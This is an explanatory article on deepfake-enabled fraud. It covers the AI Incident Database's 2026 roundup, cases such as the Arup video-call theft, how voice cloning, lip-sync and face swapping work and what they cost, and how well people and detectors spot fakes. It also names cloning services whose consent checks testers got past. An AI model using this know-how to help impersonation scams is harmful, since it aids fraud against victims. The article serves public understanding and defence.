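# Deepfake fraud at industrial scale: the AI Incident Database's February 2026 finding

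## What the AI Incident Database published in February 2026

A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. The word combines "deep learning", a branch of AI, with "fake". The journalist Danny Palmer writes in *The Hundred Million Dollar Heist and the Growing Problem of Deepfake Attacks* (2026) that the word first appeared in 2017, when most deepfakes were easy to spot and many made fun of celebrities and politicians.

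Fraudsters mainly use three techniques to impersonate people their victims already trust. Voice cloning uses a recording of a person to produce new speech in their voice. Lip-syncing alters only the mouth in real footage to match new audio. Face swapping replaces one person's face with another's, sometimes live during a call.

### The database and its entries

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection of reported harms and near-harms involving AI. It began as a spreadsheet in 2018 and held 6,173 reports by May 2026, according to slides by its executive director, Sean McGregor (*The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, 2026). It launched publicly in November 2020. The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the database on a budget that McGregor called tight in *Funding the AIID* (2026).

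Anyone may submit material to the AI Incident Database, but its contributor rankings credit the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents. Anonymous submitters are second, with 156. Atherton, who has a doctorate in English and teaches at Georgetown University, wrote the February finding and also gathers a large share of the cases used for such findings.

Each entry has an incident ID, a number that stands for one event or one closely linked set of events. An ID can hold many reports, which are news articles, official warnings or similar documents about the event. For example, a newspaper article about a scam, a later police statement and a victim's lawsuit would all go under the same ID. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the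 AI system. They also count near-harms, such as when a bank employee steps in just before a customer sends money to a scammer using a cloned voice. The editors do not determine whether each allegation is true, so the titles often include "reportedly" and "purported".

The number of incident IDs is a poor measure of the scale of fraud. ID 1256 covers 5,000 Swedish investors who reportedly lost 500 million kronor to fake investment advertisements, while ID 1339 covers one play-school owner in Indore, India, who lost 97,500 rupees (about $1,080) to someone who allegedly used a cloned voice. IDs can also overlap. Atherton uses ID 1236 for all of "Quantum AI", an investment fraud that has reportedly run in many countries since about 2020, and other IDs for single episodes of it, such as a fake video of the Irish politician Heather Humphreys.

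### Atherton's argument

Every few months, Atherton publishes a newsletter roundup of the incident IDs added to the database since the last one. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), published on 2 February 2026, covers 108 new IDs, numbers 1254 to 1361, added between the start of November 2025 and the end of January 2026. Many of the events happened earlier: an Ottawa couple's loss to a fake Elon Musk dates from October 2023, a fake video of the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest from January 2024, and an Indian election deepfake from 2020. The batch therefore shows what the editors were documenting that winter, but it cannot show that fraud rose during those three months.

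The batch also includes incidents other than fraud, such as sexual deepfakes of schoolchildren, chatbots that allegedly encouraged self-harm, an Argentine conviction that was overturned because a judge had reportedly used ChatGPT, and several mishaps with driverless taxis. But Atherton put fraud first, under a heading that called deepfake-enabled fraud "now a default business model". He wrote that the largest and most repetitive thread in the batch was impersonation for profit, meaning faking a trusted person to obtain money. He gave no total. His passage on fraud cites 19 incident IDs, 18 of them about fakes used to sell a product or an investment and one about Meta's advertising system. The full list contains other fraud cases that he left out, including a romance scam in which a British widow reportedly lost $600,000 to someone impersonating the American actor Jason Momoa.

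In most of the cases Atherton cited, a politician, broadcaster, celebrity or business leader appears to endorse a product or trading platform. The fraudsters spread the clip through large social networks and lead people who respond through a series of steps that ends with a transfer of money. Atherton found this pattern in Thailand, Sweden, Australia, Greece, Guernsey, Malta and Cyprus, with five separate incident IDs for Musk alone. Scams in which fake doctors sell health products also follow it.

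Atherton's main argument is that a fake need only be plausible enough, for long enough, to get a person from noticing it to acting on it. A viewer might see a fake video of a finance minister recommending a trading platform and leave a phone number. Even if a fact-checker exposes the video the same evening, the fraudsters already have the number and can go on by telephone. In the previous edition (Atherton, 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*), whose text he revised in March 2026, he made the point that people recognise a face at once but need time to check a claim. If he is right, a flawless fake is worth little more to a fraudster than a passable one, and detection protects a viewer only if it works before the viewer responds.

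Atherton did not test this. Nothing in the batch measures how long victims looked at a clip or whether a cruder one would have worked as well. Some of the losses are also unlikely to have depended on a single moment of belief. An elderly American woman allegedly lost $50,000 in gift cards and cryptocurrency to a fake Elon Musk, which suggests a longer deception in which the fake was at most the first step. The argument fits the advertisements best, because there the fraudsters want only a click or a phone number from the first contact.

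The "industrial fraud stack" consists of the deepfake and the systems that help fraudsters profit from it. In software, a stack is a set of tools arranged in layers, each relying on the one beneath. In Atherton's account, the deepfake is the front layer, where the victim meets the fraud. Behind it are the platforms' systems for targeting and optimising advertisements, and behind those are the "cash-transfer funnels" through which victims pay. Fraudsters see which version of a clip draws clicks and messages, alter it cheaply and run it again. This is why Atherton called impersonation "repeatable infrastructure" and warned against treating deepfakes as only a problem of false content. Near the end, he wrote that cheap realism, distribution and weak verification together make "industrialized credibility capture".

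Some of these claims have more support than others. The repetition is clear from the incident titles. For the advertising layer, Atherton cited one entry, ID 1268, on reports that Meta's automated systems had enabled large-scale revenue from fraud. He cited nothing for the low cost of the fakes or for how fraudsters adjust them in response to clicks. A business model normally means a way to make a profit, but the batch has many figures for what victims lost and none for what fraudsters spent. The word "default" is therefore based on how often the pattern recurs in news reports and on an editor's long familiarity with them.

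### What The Guardian added

On 6 February, the British newspaper The Guardian published an article by Aisha Down that presented the roundup as a study showing that deepfake fraud was taking place on an industrial scale. In the next edition of *AI Incident Roundup*, in May, Atherton (2026) wrote that Down had taken up his analysis. Calling the roundup a study overstates what Atherton did. He wrote an editorial article about additions to a database, as he does several times a year, and did not draw a sample or interview victims.

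Down also combined the roundup with material from other sources, and a quick reader could credit all of it to the database. The description of impersonation for profit is Atherton's, and so are examples such as the investment video of Western Australia's premier. Down gave the premier's first name as Robert, but he is Roger Cook and is correctly named in ID 1261.

The one statistic about the database was Simon Mylius's calculation that fraud had been the largest group of incidents in 11 of the past 12 months. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, describes Mylius as an affiliate researcher at MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He and his colleagues built the AI Incident Tracker, which uses language models to sort the database's incidents by type of risk and severity of harm. The relevant heading in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's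 *AI Incident Tracker*, "Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation", is broader than deepfake fraud, since a scam can use AI without faking anyone's face or voice.

Mylius also told the newspaper that almost anybody could now produce fake content. Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher who studies scams that use AI, said that costs were falling and models were improving quickly. Their remarks support the roundup's unsourced claim that the fakes are cheap, but they are expert opinion and include no prices.

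The article also describes two cases that are not among the 108 IDs and came from the newspaper's own reporting: a company in Singapore that made a payment after a video call with faked executives, and a job applicant with a faked face. Both differ from the fake endorsements that dominate Atherton's passage. Those advertisements go out in bulk to strangers, most of whom ignore them, whereas a fraudster on a call targets one company and has to answer questions live. We can therefore infer little about how common fake executives and job applicants are from evidence that fake endorsements have become routine.

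### Four tests of industrial scale

Atherton used "industrial" without defining it, and the word can mean anything from "frequent" to "run like a factory". This reference interprets the term using four tests: low unit cost, repetition of one template, division of labour, and many victims across countries. Neither Atherton nor Down proposed these tests.

Low unit cost means that one more fake costs little compared with what it may bring in. An operator can then make many fakes, discard those that fail and still profit from a tiny response rate. A fraud that takes a specialist several weeks for each target does not meet this criterion, however convincing the result. The database seldom contains enough information to judge unit cost, because reporters rarely learn which tool the fraudsters used. Atherton made this point to Booth, who found that more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involved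 an unknown developer. The evidence has to come from the prices of tools and services, or from the accounts of people who have used them.

Scammers who repeat a template keep the same script, format and route to payment but change the face. In his May roundup, Atherton observed that the same general scam template can operate across borders but often uses somebody familiar to the local audience. A Greek minister and a Thai newsreader can fill the same role. Similar clips do not prove a common author, because fraudsters copy one another and unconnected groups may arrive at the same script. Shared wording, web addresses or brand names, as with Quantum AI, are stronger evidence that one operation or supplier is behind several cases.

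Division of labour means that different people or firms handle different stages, such as making the fake, finding the targets, talking to them and moving the money. Finished advertisements show little of this, and the best evidence comes from prosecutors, leaked files and former workers. For example, in September 2026 prosecutors in Taipei charged 57 people over a romance scam that had allegedly used voice-cloning technology. According to a report on the AI Incident Database's site, the prosecutors allege that the group had separate teams for "lead generation", "new customers", "public relations" and "returning customers". The database lists the case as ID 1824.

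A scheme has many victims across countries only if the number of victims is large and they live in several countries. The Taipei prosecutors allege more than 20,000 victims and at least NT$900 million (about $28 million) in losses. That is enough victims, but they would also have to be in several countries. Incidents in twenty countries do not establish that one scheme had victims in all of them, since twenty local gangs would produce much the same news reports. Large losses are not enough either. A single company may lose more to one call than hundreds of households lose to an advertisement, but the call passes this test only if the same group, or customers of the same supplier, used the method on many others.

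A scheme that passes all four tests is fully industrial, and one that passes two or three is partly so. Some of the tests are more relevant to AI than others. Criminals could divide their work and find victims abroad long before they could clone a voice, so a large, well-organised gang that uses deepfakes may owe its size to something else. AI could make the clearest difference to cost and repetition, because a new face or language once meant hiring an actor or filming again.

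## Early cloned-voice and fake-video thefts, 2019 to 2024

Between 2019 and 2024, a single theft with a faked voice or face could make international news. Many of the beliefs people held then about the skill and cost involved are now outdated. Two of the best-known cases targeted a British energy firm in 2019 and the engineering firm Arup in January 2024. A wave of advertisements with fake celebrities appeared in 2023, and these look much more like the cases in Atherton's roundup.

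### A phone call to a British energy firm, 2019

In March 2019 the chief executive of a British energy firm took a call from someone he believed to be his boss, the head of the German parent company. The caller wanted €220,000 ($243,000) sent to a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and the executive sent it. The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019) reported the theft, relying mainly on Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes. The insurer declined to name either company.

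According to Kirsch, the fraudsters called three times. After the transfer they rang to say that the parent company had sent money to reimburse the British firm. Later that day they rang again, still posing as the German boss, and asked for a second payment. The executive had begun to doubt them because the reimbursement had not arrived and the call came from an Austrian number, and he did not pay again. The fraudsters moved the first payment from the Hungarian account to Mexico and then to other places. Euler Hermes covered the whole claim. The police investigation ended, and Kirsch knew of no suspects.

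The evidence that AI generated the voice is thin. The executive recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. Kirsch believed that the fraudsters had used commercial voice-generating software, and when he recorded his own voice with one such product, he thought the copy sounded real. His experiment suggests that software on sale in 2019 could have produced the voice, but it doesn't show that anyone used it on this call. The newspaper mentioned no recording that an analyst could have examined.

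A pseudonymous reader commenting on a blog post by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2019) called the whole story speculation and asked why the caller could not have been a human impersonator, since radio pranksters regularly fool public figures without AI. The objection is sound, though an anonymous comment carries little authority. In *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Jon Bateman (2020) similarly noted of voice fraud in general that skilled mimics can copy a voice unaided and cover their mistakes by creating a false sense of urgency, and a one-hour deadline creates that kind of urgency.

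In Bateman's description of such a call, the criminal controls the cloned voice from a keyboard, which would also have made it awkward to answer an executive's questions without odd pauses. Bateman nevertheless accepted that the 2019 fraudsters had "apparently" cloned the voice. The use of AI is plausible but unproven, though the theft itself is well documented.

Several officials told the newspaper they had never before heard of a crime in which the criminals clearly used AI. But Philipp Amann of Europol, the European police agency, said that earlier attacks might have gone unreported or that authorities might have failed to notice the technology. Financial industry contacts told the Carnegie Endowment (2020) that the case was not isolated, but its article gave no details of others.

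### A video meeting at Arup, 2024

The Arup theft was about a hundred times larger. In mid-January 2024 a finance employee in the firm's Hong Kong office received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. Fortune (2024) reported that he was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside. Over about a week he made 15 transfers, totalling HK$200 million ($25.6 million), to five bank accounts. The police received a report on 29 January but did not name the company. Arup identified itself in May, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*.

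A video meeting with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues persuaded the employee. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, put the number of people at four to six. The "CFO" spent most of the meeting giving instructions about investments and transfers, then ended it in a hurry. The fraudsters continued by instant message. They also used email and one-to-one video calls to make the story more credible.

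The fraudsters had recorded the meeting in advance, so nobody in it answered the employee's questions. In *LCQ9*, a written reply to legislators in June 2024, Hong Kong's security secretary said police believed the fraudsters had downloaded public video clips and recordings of the officer's voice and used them to generate the meeting. Tyler Chan Chi-wing, a senior police inspector, told The Standard that fraudsters pose as bosses because subordinates tend not to interrupt them, and claim to be busy so that nobody asks for clarification. One question could normally expose a recording, but this one only had to deceive a junior colleague in a short, one-sided meeting.

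The evidence that AI was used is stronger here than in 2019, because both the police and the victim company described faked media. Police superintendent Baron Chan told reporters that everyone in the meeting except the victim was an impersonation (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). The government's later reply mentioned footage of only one impersonated officer, so the number of faked colleagues is less certain than the usual retelling suggests. Arup's chair, Jerome Frost, wrote in Arup's *Financial Statement 2024* (2025) that the criminals had used "fake voice, signatures and images", so the video was one part of a larger deception. Rob Greig, the firm's chief information officer, preferred to call the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering", meaning the manipulation of people rather than computers. He pointed out in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize*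 (2025) that the criminals had not compromised any of Arup's systems.

Police had made no arrests by early February and were still investigating in June. Arup (2024) put the total cost of the fraud at £25.4 million. The employee had transferred HK$200 million ($25.6 million), worth about £20 million at the time, so the rest presumably went on the response, which included an independent investigation by outside experts. Arup's *Financial Statements and Reports for the year ended 31 March 2025* (2025) list no further cost, and the note on the fraud does not mention any recovered money. *Accounts show firm has shelled out more than £43m on cost-cutting*, an article in the trade magazine Building, described the incident as resolved. That could mean that Arup recovered something, or only that it had nothing more to pay.

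On 20 May 2024 someone tried much the same method on a multinational trading company in Hong Kong. A staff member received a WhatsApp message from a supposed chief financial officer in Britain, joined a video meeting of nearly 30 minutes and was told to transfer almost HK$4 million (about $500,000). Police again suspected that the fraudsters had altered public footage. The government did not say whether the same people were responsible. Newspapers had already described the January method, so others could have copied it.

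### Advertisements with famous faces, 2023 and 2024

In early October 2023, several American celebrities warned their followers about fake advertisements. The actor Tom Hanks wrote on Instagram that an AI version of him was promoting a dental plan. The television presenter Gayle King disowned a video in which she seemed to recommend a weight-loss product. The YouTube star MrBeast complained about a TikTok advertisement in which a fake version of him offered new iPhones for $2. At about the same time, fake clips of the BBC presenters Matthew Amroliwala and Sally Bundock promoted an investment scheme supposedly backed by Elon Musk.

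Fraudsters soon began using politicians' faces too. In January 2024, a video with a faked voice showed Hong Kong's leader, John Lee, selling investment products, according to *Deepfake*, a guide from HKCERT, the city's computer emergency response centre. In Australia, fraudsters used fake videos of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, to promote investments during 2024.

Bateman had already named the difference between these clips and the company thefts. A "narrowcast" fake goes privately to a chosen target, such as a payroll officer, while a "broadcast" fake goes publicly to a mass audience. The Arup fraudsters had to identify an employee who could move money, learn whose orders he followed and find footage of that person. Fraudsters running an advertisement could pick a celebrity with hours of footage online and wait for victims to click.

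Fraudsters also came to lose less when someone saw through a fake. In 2019, they lost their only victim when the British executive noticed the Austrian number. By contrast, suppose, with invented figures, that an advertising clip reaches a million people and one in 50,000 eventually pays $5,000. The fraudsters take $100,000 from 20 victims, even though the other 999,980 people ignored or disbelieved the clip. They can then run the same clip again, whereas a fake of Arup's chief financial officer is of little use outside Arup.

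The losses are also harder to see because they fall on scattered individuals. A celebrity can establish that an endorsement is false, but usually has no idea how many people paid. Hong Kong's police began counting online fakes of officials and celebrities in November 2023 and had found 21 by the end of May 2024, 19 of them through reports from the public. Six months later the total was still 21, according to another reply to legislators, the Hong Kong government's *LCQ21*. The police had received no report of anyone losing money as a direct result of the videos. The videos may have failed, or victims may have handed over their money weeks later to someone on the telephone and never mentioned the clip to the police. The count is evidence that fraudsters were trying the method in Hong Kong, but it gives no sign that the method was growing there in 2024.

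### What experts believed before 2025

In 2020 Bateman judged the financial threat from AI-generated media to be low. He had consulted more than thirty people from financial firms, technology companies and regulators at a private meeting that February. Some in the financial industry ranked deepfakes among their most serious technology problems, while others thought them overhyped and expected existing checks to adapt. Most had little evidence to draw on, since there were only a handful of documented cases.

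Opinions also differed on how much skill voice-cloning fraud required. Bobby Filar, a data scientist at the security company Endgame, told The Wall Street Journal in 2019 that nobody needed a doctorate in mathematics to use voice-cloning services. According to Bateman, one leading seller claimed that five minutes of recorded speech was enough for a convincing copy. But Bateman expected cloned-voice schemes to take more work than ordinary fraud, because a criminal had to plan each call and control it personally. He thought deepfakes would therefore appeal mostly to technically skilled criminals with carefully tailored schemes.

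That expectation fitted the Arup theft but not the advertisements, whose makers didn't have to plan for each victim. It also became less true of calls as the tools improved. About a year after the theft, Greig described making a live deepfake of himself with open-source software in about 45 minutes. The result was not very convincing, even though he had the advantage of being his own model, but it showed how quickly someone could make a first attempt.

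Bateman was less accurate about who would lose money to broadcast fakes. In his ten scenarios, individuals and payroll departments faced private calls and messages, while broadcast fakes threatened share prices, banks, markets and regulators. He foresaw false celebrity endorsements, but only as a way to push up a company's shares. None of the scenarios had a fake celebrity selling a worthless investment directly to the public, the pattern Atherton later found across several continents. Bateman also thought some people would find a call from a governor or president strange. That was reasonable for a phone call, but politicians regularly address the public on video, so a prime minister in an advertisement raises less suspicion.

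Irakli Beridze, who headed a United Nations centre on AI and robotics, came closer in 2019. He suggested that a video call with a boss's familiar voice and expressions would remove a victim's doubts entirely, and the Arup employee did overcome his doubts. After that theft, Hong Kong's police advised people to ask callers to turn their heads or answer test questions. This was good advice against a recording, but it offers less protection against a live face swap, which Bateman had described as possible in 2020 and which fraudsters later used against companies.

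Bateman's prediction that most criminals would keep to older methods held up well through 2024, at least in Hong Kong. A legislator there cited a study that had reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in a year. But the police, who had counted deepfake cases separately since 2023, knew of only three by the end of May 2024. In one of them, a gang had used face swaps to apply for loans worth HK$200,000. The police had recorded 31,843 technology crimes of all kinds in the first 11 months of 2023, with losses of HK$5.1 billion.

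The small number of cases could still involve large sums. In October 2024 the Hong Kong police broke up a triad-run gang that had used deepfakes in online dating to draw people across Asia into cryptocurrency investments, and arrested 27 people. The police figures counted this as one deepfake case, although it had many victims and involved more than HK$360 million (about $46 million), which was more than the Arup theft.

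## How voice cloning and fake video became cheap, 2022 to 2026

In 2020 Bateman expected voice-cloning fraud to attract mainly skilled criminals. By 2025, commercial websites let users copy a stranger's voice from a short clip, often for free. Lip-sync videos and face swaps have also become easier to make, but there is much less published evidence about their price and quality.

### How the four techniques work

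A voice-cloning system has two main parts, an encoder and a speech generator. The encoder turns a recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises how the speaker sounds regardless of the words spoken. The generator takes the embedding and a text, and produces audio of that text in a matching voice. Developers train the generator beforehand on many hours of speech from many people, so the recording only has to supply what is particular to one speaker, and a few seconds can be enough.

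Software can also use embeddings to measure how alike two voices are. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used embeddings of 192 numbers. If a and b are the embeddings of two recordings, their similarity is c = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), the cosine of the angle between them. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. Banks that identify customers by voice rely on similar comparisons. A good clone should score highly, and Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, expect a typical bank system to accept clones as the customer, including some that people would hear as somebody else.

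Live voice conversion starts from speech instead of text. The fraudster talks, and the software replaces the sound of their voice with the target's. This takes a fraction of a second, so the fraudster can hold a conversation with only a slight delay and no typing. But the words and timing, and much of the accent and rhythm, are still the fraudster's.

To make a lip-sync video, a model trained on footage of people talking predicts which mouth shapes fit a new soundtrack. It redraws the mouth in each frame and leaves the rest of the picture alone. Since most of the picture is real, a fraudster needs little footage. The fake advertisement with Western Australia's premier, Roger Cook, used less than ten seconds of real footage.

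Face-swapping software takes the identity of a face from pictures of the target, and the pose, expression and lighting from video of a performer. It then blends the new face into the performer's video. Early programs needed hundreds or thousands of pictures and long training for each target. Newer ones, which developers train once on many faces, can work from a single photograph.

| Technique | What it needs | Cost in 2025 and 2026 | Live use | Where it still tends to fail |
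|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice cloning | A few seconds to a few minutes of speech, and a text | Free to about $20 a month | Possible if someone, or a chatbot, supplies the text quickly | Accents, strong emotion, long unscripted speech |
| Live voice conversion | A sample of the target and a person to speak | Free software and a fairly powerful computer | Yes, with a slight delay | Background noise, laughter, crying, the speaker's own accent |
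| Lip-sync video | Footage of the target and a soundtrack | Free software or a paid service | Usually prepared in advance | Teeth, side views, expressions that do not fit the words |
| Face swap | One or more photographs and a person to perform | Free software and a fairly powerful computer | Yes | Edges of the face, side views, hands passing in front |

The voice-cloning prices come from consumer groups' tests. Costs for the other three are less certain, because they depend on the fraudster's equipment and patience.

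### Shorter samples and lower prices

In 2023 the security company McAfee reported that three seconds of speech was enough to make a clone with an 85% match to the original speaker. One seller had wanted five minutes of speech in 2020. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) still cited McAfee's figure. McAfee sells protection against scams, and an 85% match does not mean that the clone would fool 85% of listeners.

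In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The price of a finished fake is rarely known, but according to Barrington and colleagues, the political consultant behind this one paid a magician, Paul Carpenter, $150 to create the audio. Carpenter used ElevenLabs, which offered voice cloning for as little as $5 a month, so most of the $150 paid for his time, and the total came to less than a cent per call.

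Later in 2024 a Florida man, Jay Shooster, said that scammers had copied his voice and nearly persuaded his parents to pay $30,000 in fake bail, according to the OECD's machine-written summary *AI Voice-Cloning Scam Targets Florida Family* (2024). He believed they had used 15 seconds of audio from a television appearance.

By March 2025, four of the six voice-cloning services that the American organisation Consumer Reports tested let users create a custom clone for free, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025). In July 2026 one of the six, Speechify, accepted voice samples of 5 to 60 seconds, but its cheapest plan with cloning cost $19 a month, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026). The complaint adds that Speechify bills a full year at once, which would make the minimum payment $228. That is still far less than the thousands of dollars a single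 successful scam call can bring in.

The shortest sample a service accepts may not give the best clone. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) supplied about four minutes of clean speech per person for the clones they tested in October 2024, described in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*. Tang and Groh made their clones from excerpts of interviews and podcasts that averaged about 12 seconds. These excerpts were closer to what a fraudster could find online, and the clones resembled the speakers well but not perfectly.

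The skill needed to use these services has fallen further than their price. A user uploads or records a clip, types some text and downloads the result. The websites automate most of the technical work, but the fraudster still has to conduct the call.

### Whether the services check for consent

The same six companies could have made misuse harder by checking that the person in the recording had agreed. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of them, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, did not take basic steps to prevent unauthorised cloning. They only asked users to tick a box stating that they had the right to use the voice, and the testers easily cloned a voice from publicly available audio.

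Of the six well-known services, only Descript had a check that gave the testers much trouble. It required a recording of a specific consent statement, which NBC Miami called a somewhat effective safeguard. Resemble AI also did more than the other four, requiring users to record the voice in real time, but the testers got past this check easily.

Sixteen months later, the Consumer Federation of America addressed a complaint about Speechify to state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency. Law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, prepared the complaint. By then Speechify also displayed a script for the speaker to read, but the complaint alleges that neither the script nor the tick box established whether the speaker had consented. According to the complaint, the students cloned the voices of a private person and Biden,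 and had the Biden clone repeat the New Hampshire message. No regulator had ruled on these allegations, but they match what Consumer Reports had found at the same company.

Stricter checks would make voice cloning harder for some honest users. Lavan and colleagues note that people who have lost the ability to speak can use a clone of their former voice, but they cannot read out a consent statement. A company could make exceptions for them, but it would have to review each request individually.

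Checks at the companies would also not affect software that people run on their own computers. The share of fraud that depends on commercial websites is unknown. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1482* (2026), which records an extortion in Washington state, lists the developer of the voice tool as unknown.

### Whether people can tell a cloned voice

Barrington and colleagues tested whether voice clones sound like the people they copy. Without mentioning AI, they asked 304 people to listen to pairs of clips and decide whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was a clone of the speaker in the other, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for two different people with similar voices.

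In Tang and Groh's more recent and much larger test, 1,290 listeners made almost 125,000 judgments about the voices of 100 public figures. They took a clone and a real recording of the same person for two different people in 41% of responses, which makes clones look less convincing than they did in the earlier test. But listeners made the same mistake in 31% of responses to two separate real recordings of one person, so cloning added only ten percentage points to the error rate, compared with a drop of about 17 points between the medians in the earlier test.

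The way the clips were recorded probably explains much of the difference in the totals. Tang and Groh took their clips from separate interviews and podcasts, where microphones, moods and subjects vary. Barrington and colleagues' speakers recorded all their clips through one web application. Real calls from relatives vary at least as much as interviews do, so a slightly wrong voice on a bad line may not raise suspicion.

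People also do poorly when researchers tell them to look for AI. A second group of 300 listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study correctly identified 61% of clones and 67% of real voices, where guessing would give 50%. They did better with longer clips and unscripted speech. Lavan and colleagues found even less difference between clones and real voices. Their 50 British listeners labelled 58% of clones and 62% of real voices as human, a gap small enough to be due to chance. When another 50 people heard a wider mix of voices, the figures were 70% and 72%.

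Lavan and colleagues improved their voice clones by cleaning up every recording, removing breaths and regenerating faulty clips. A fraudster can do the same with a clip prepared in advance, but not while answering questions live in a cloned voice.

The same study included AI voices that did not copy anybody, and listeners judged only about 40% of those human. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) reported a very different result with similar voices. The researchers added hesitations and filler words to short scam scripts, had both people and software deliver them, and asked 22 listeners which were human. The listeners were right 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. Most of them took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. The test used only two human and two AI voices, so the peculiarities of those voices could explain much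 of the result. Still, it suggests that "um" and "uh" are no longer a useful sign of a human speaker.

Summaries of older studies report that listeners detect fake voices more accurately. A meta-analysis cited in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) put average accuracy at 62%, but from only eight results on audio, while a study of more than 1,200 people found 73%. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that many studies found accuracy between 60% and 80%. According to Barrington and colleagues, the older tests that reached 70% or more did not use the best commercial cloning tools of their time, so the higher figures may overstate how well listeners detect fake voices today.

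None of this supports the security company Doppel's claim, reported in CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn*, that fewer than 10% of people can recognise an audio deepfake. In Barrington and colleagues' test, 79% of listeners did better than chance on the clones. Doppel may mean something stricter by "recognise", such as spotting nearly every fake, but readers could easily take the figure to mean that most people can hardly detect fakes at all.

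Training people to detect fake speech has had mixed results. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* cites evidence that practice sessions can help but an education in computing does not. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake speech but did not make their answers more accurate.

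### Whether people can tell a fake video

Harvard researcher Fred Heiding told The Guardian in February 2026 that cloned voices were excellent but that video still had room for improvement. The voice studies largely support him on voices. Clones sound about as human as real people, at least in short clips, although Tang and Groh's results from November show that they still don't perfectly match a particular person's voice.

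Evidence on video is more mixed. Barrington and colleagues cite some studies in which people did only slightly better than chance with videos of people talking, and another, by Groh and colleagues, in which people identified fabricated political speeches at least 80% of the time. People in that study did worse with sound alone, so the picture evidently helped somewhat, which fits Heiding's comparison. But political speeches are unusual because many people know the speakers and have some idea of what they would say.

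All of these video tests predate April 2025, and video tools have improved since, so the tests cannot establish how large the gap between voice and video was in December 2026. Heiding's judgment still seems fair for live calls, where a face swap has to keep up with every turn of the head. For example, an interviewer noticed visual flaws in the fake job applicant The Guardian described. But fraudsters can make live fakes good enough to attempt a theft, as when someone reportedly used real-time video to impersonate Kaarel Kotkas, chief executive of the identity-checking company Veriff, on WhatsApp in 2025. Atherton lists this as ID 1502.

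The remaining flaws matter less in advertisements. The maker of a lip-sync clip can choose frontal footage, discard poor attempts and show the result on a small phone screen. If Atherton is right that a fake only needs to be plausible until the viewer clicks, such clips were good enough well before Heiding spoke.

### Whether software can tell

Detection software performs much worse on fakes from the internet than on the collections researchers use to develop it. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) gathered 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio that had circulated in 2024, in 52 languages. On a standard measure of how well a detector separates fake from real, leading open-source detectors scored 50% lower on the video and 48% lower on the audio than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors and open-source ones given further training on the new material did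 better, but still did not match human forensic analysts.

This is probably because a detector learns the traces left by the tools in its training data. Fraudsters use other tools, and social networks compress the files, which blurs whatever traces remain. The 2024 material is already old for this technology, so the exact figures are a weak guide to the detectors or fakes of late 2026. The problem is likely to recur with each new generation of tools.

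Fake phone calls are also hard to detect in time. Barrington and colleagues point out that most detection techniques examine a recording afterwards, not a call in progress, and that monitoring every call would raise privacy concerns. A bank can keep a suspicious recording for analysis, but a parent who hears a child sobbing has only a few seconds to judge the call and no software to help.

### Calls about a relative in trouble

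Family-emergency calls need only a voice, so they show what cheap cloning can do without video. In a typical call, the victim hears what sounds like a relative in distress, and then someone else takes over and demands money. Criminals used this script before voice cloning existed, relying on a muffled voice and a grandparent's willingness to supply the name.

On 23 March 2026, Mark Young of Washington state heard what he thought was his daughter after a car crash, and then a man told him that she had been kidnapped. Young told The Spokesman-Review, a Spokane newspaper, that he withdrew $5,000 and sent half to Mexico from a Walmart in Pullman and half from another in Moscow, Idaho. He then withdrew another $5,000 and sent it from two shops in Lewiston. The man made him read out the mile markers along the road and let him speak to his "daughter" a couple more times. The AI Incident Database's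 *Mark A. Young* lists a total loss of $13,000 and a call of about 30 hours. The caller wanted another $17,000, but a bank manager in Pullman and the police established that the daughter was safe.

Two months later Deborah Del Mastro, of Martinez in the San Francisco Bay Area, received a call from a man who said a Mexican drug cartel had her 37-year-old daughter. He played a voice that sobbed, apologised and said it was scared, then cut it off. Arshad reports that Del Mastro followed the caller's orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. He said her daughter would be waiting at a grocery store. When nobody was there, Del Mastro phoned her daughter, who had been at work the whole time. The database lists the case as ID 1505.

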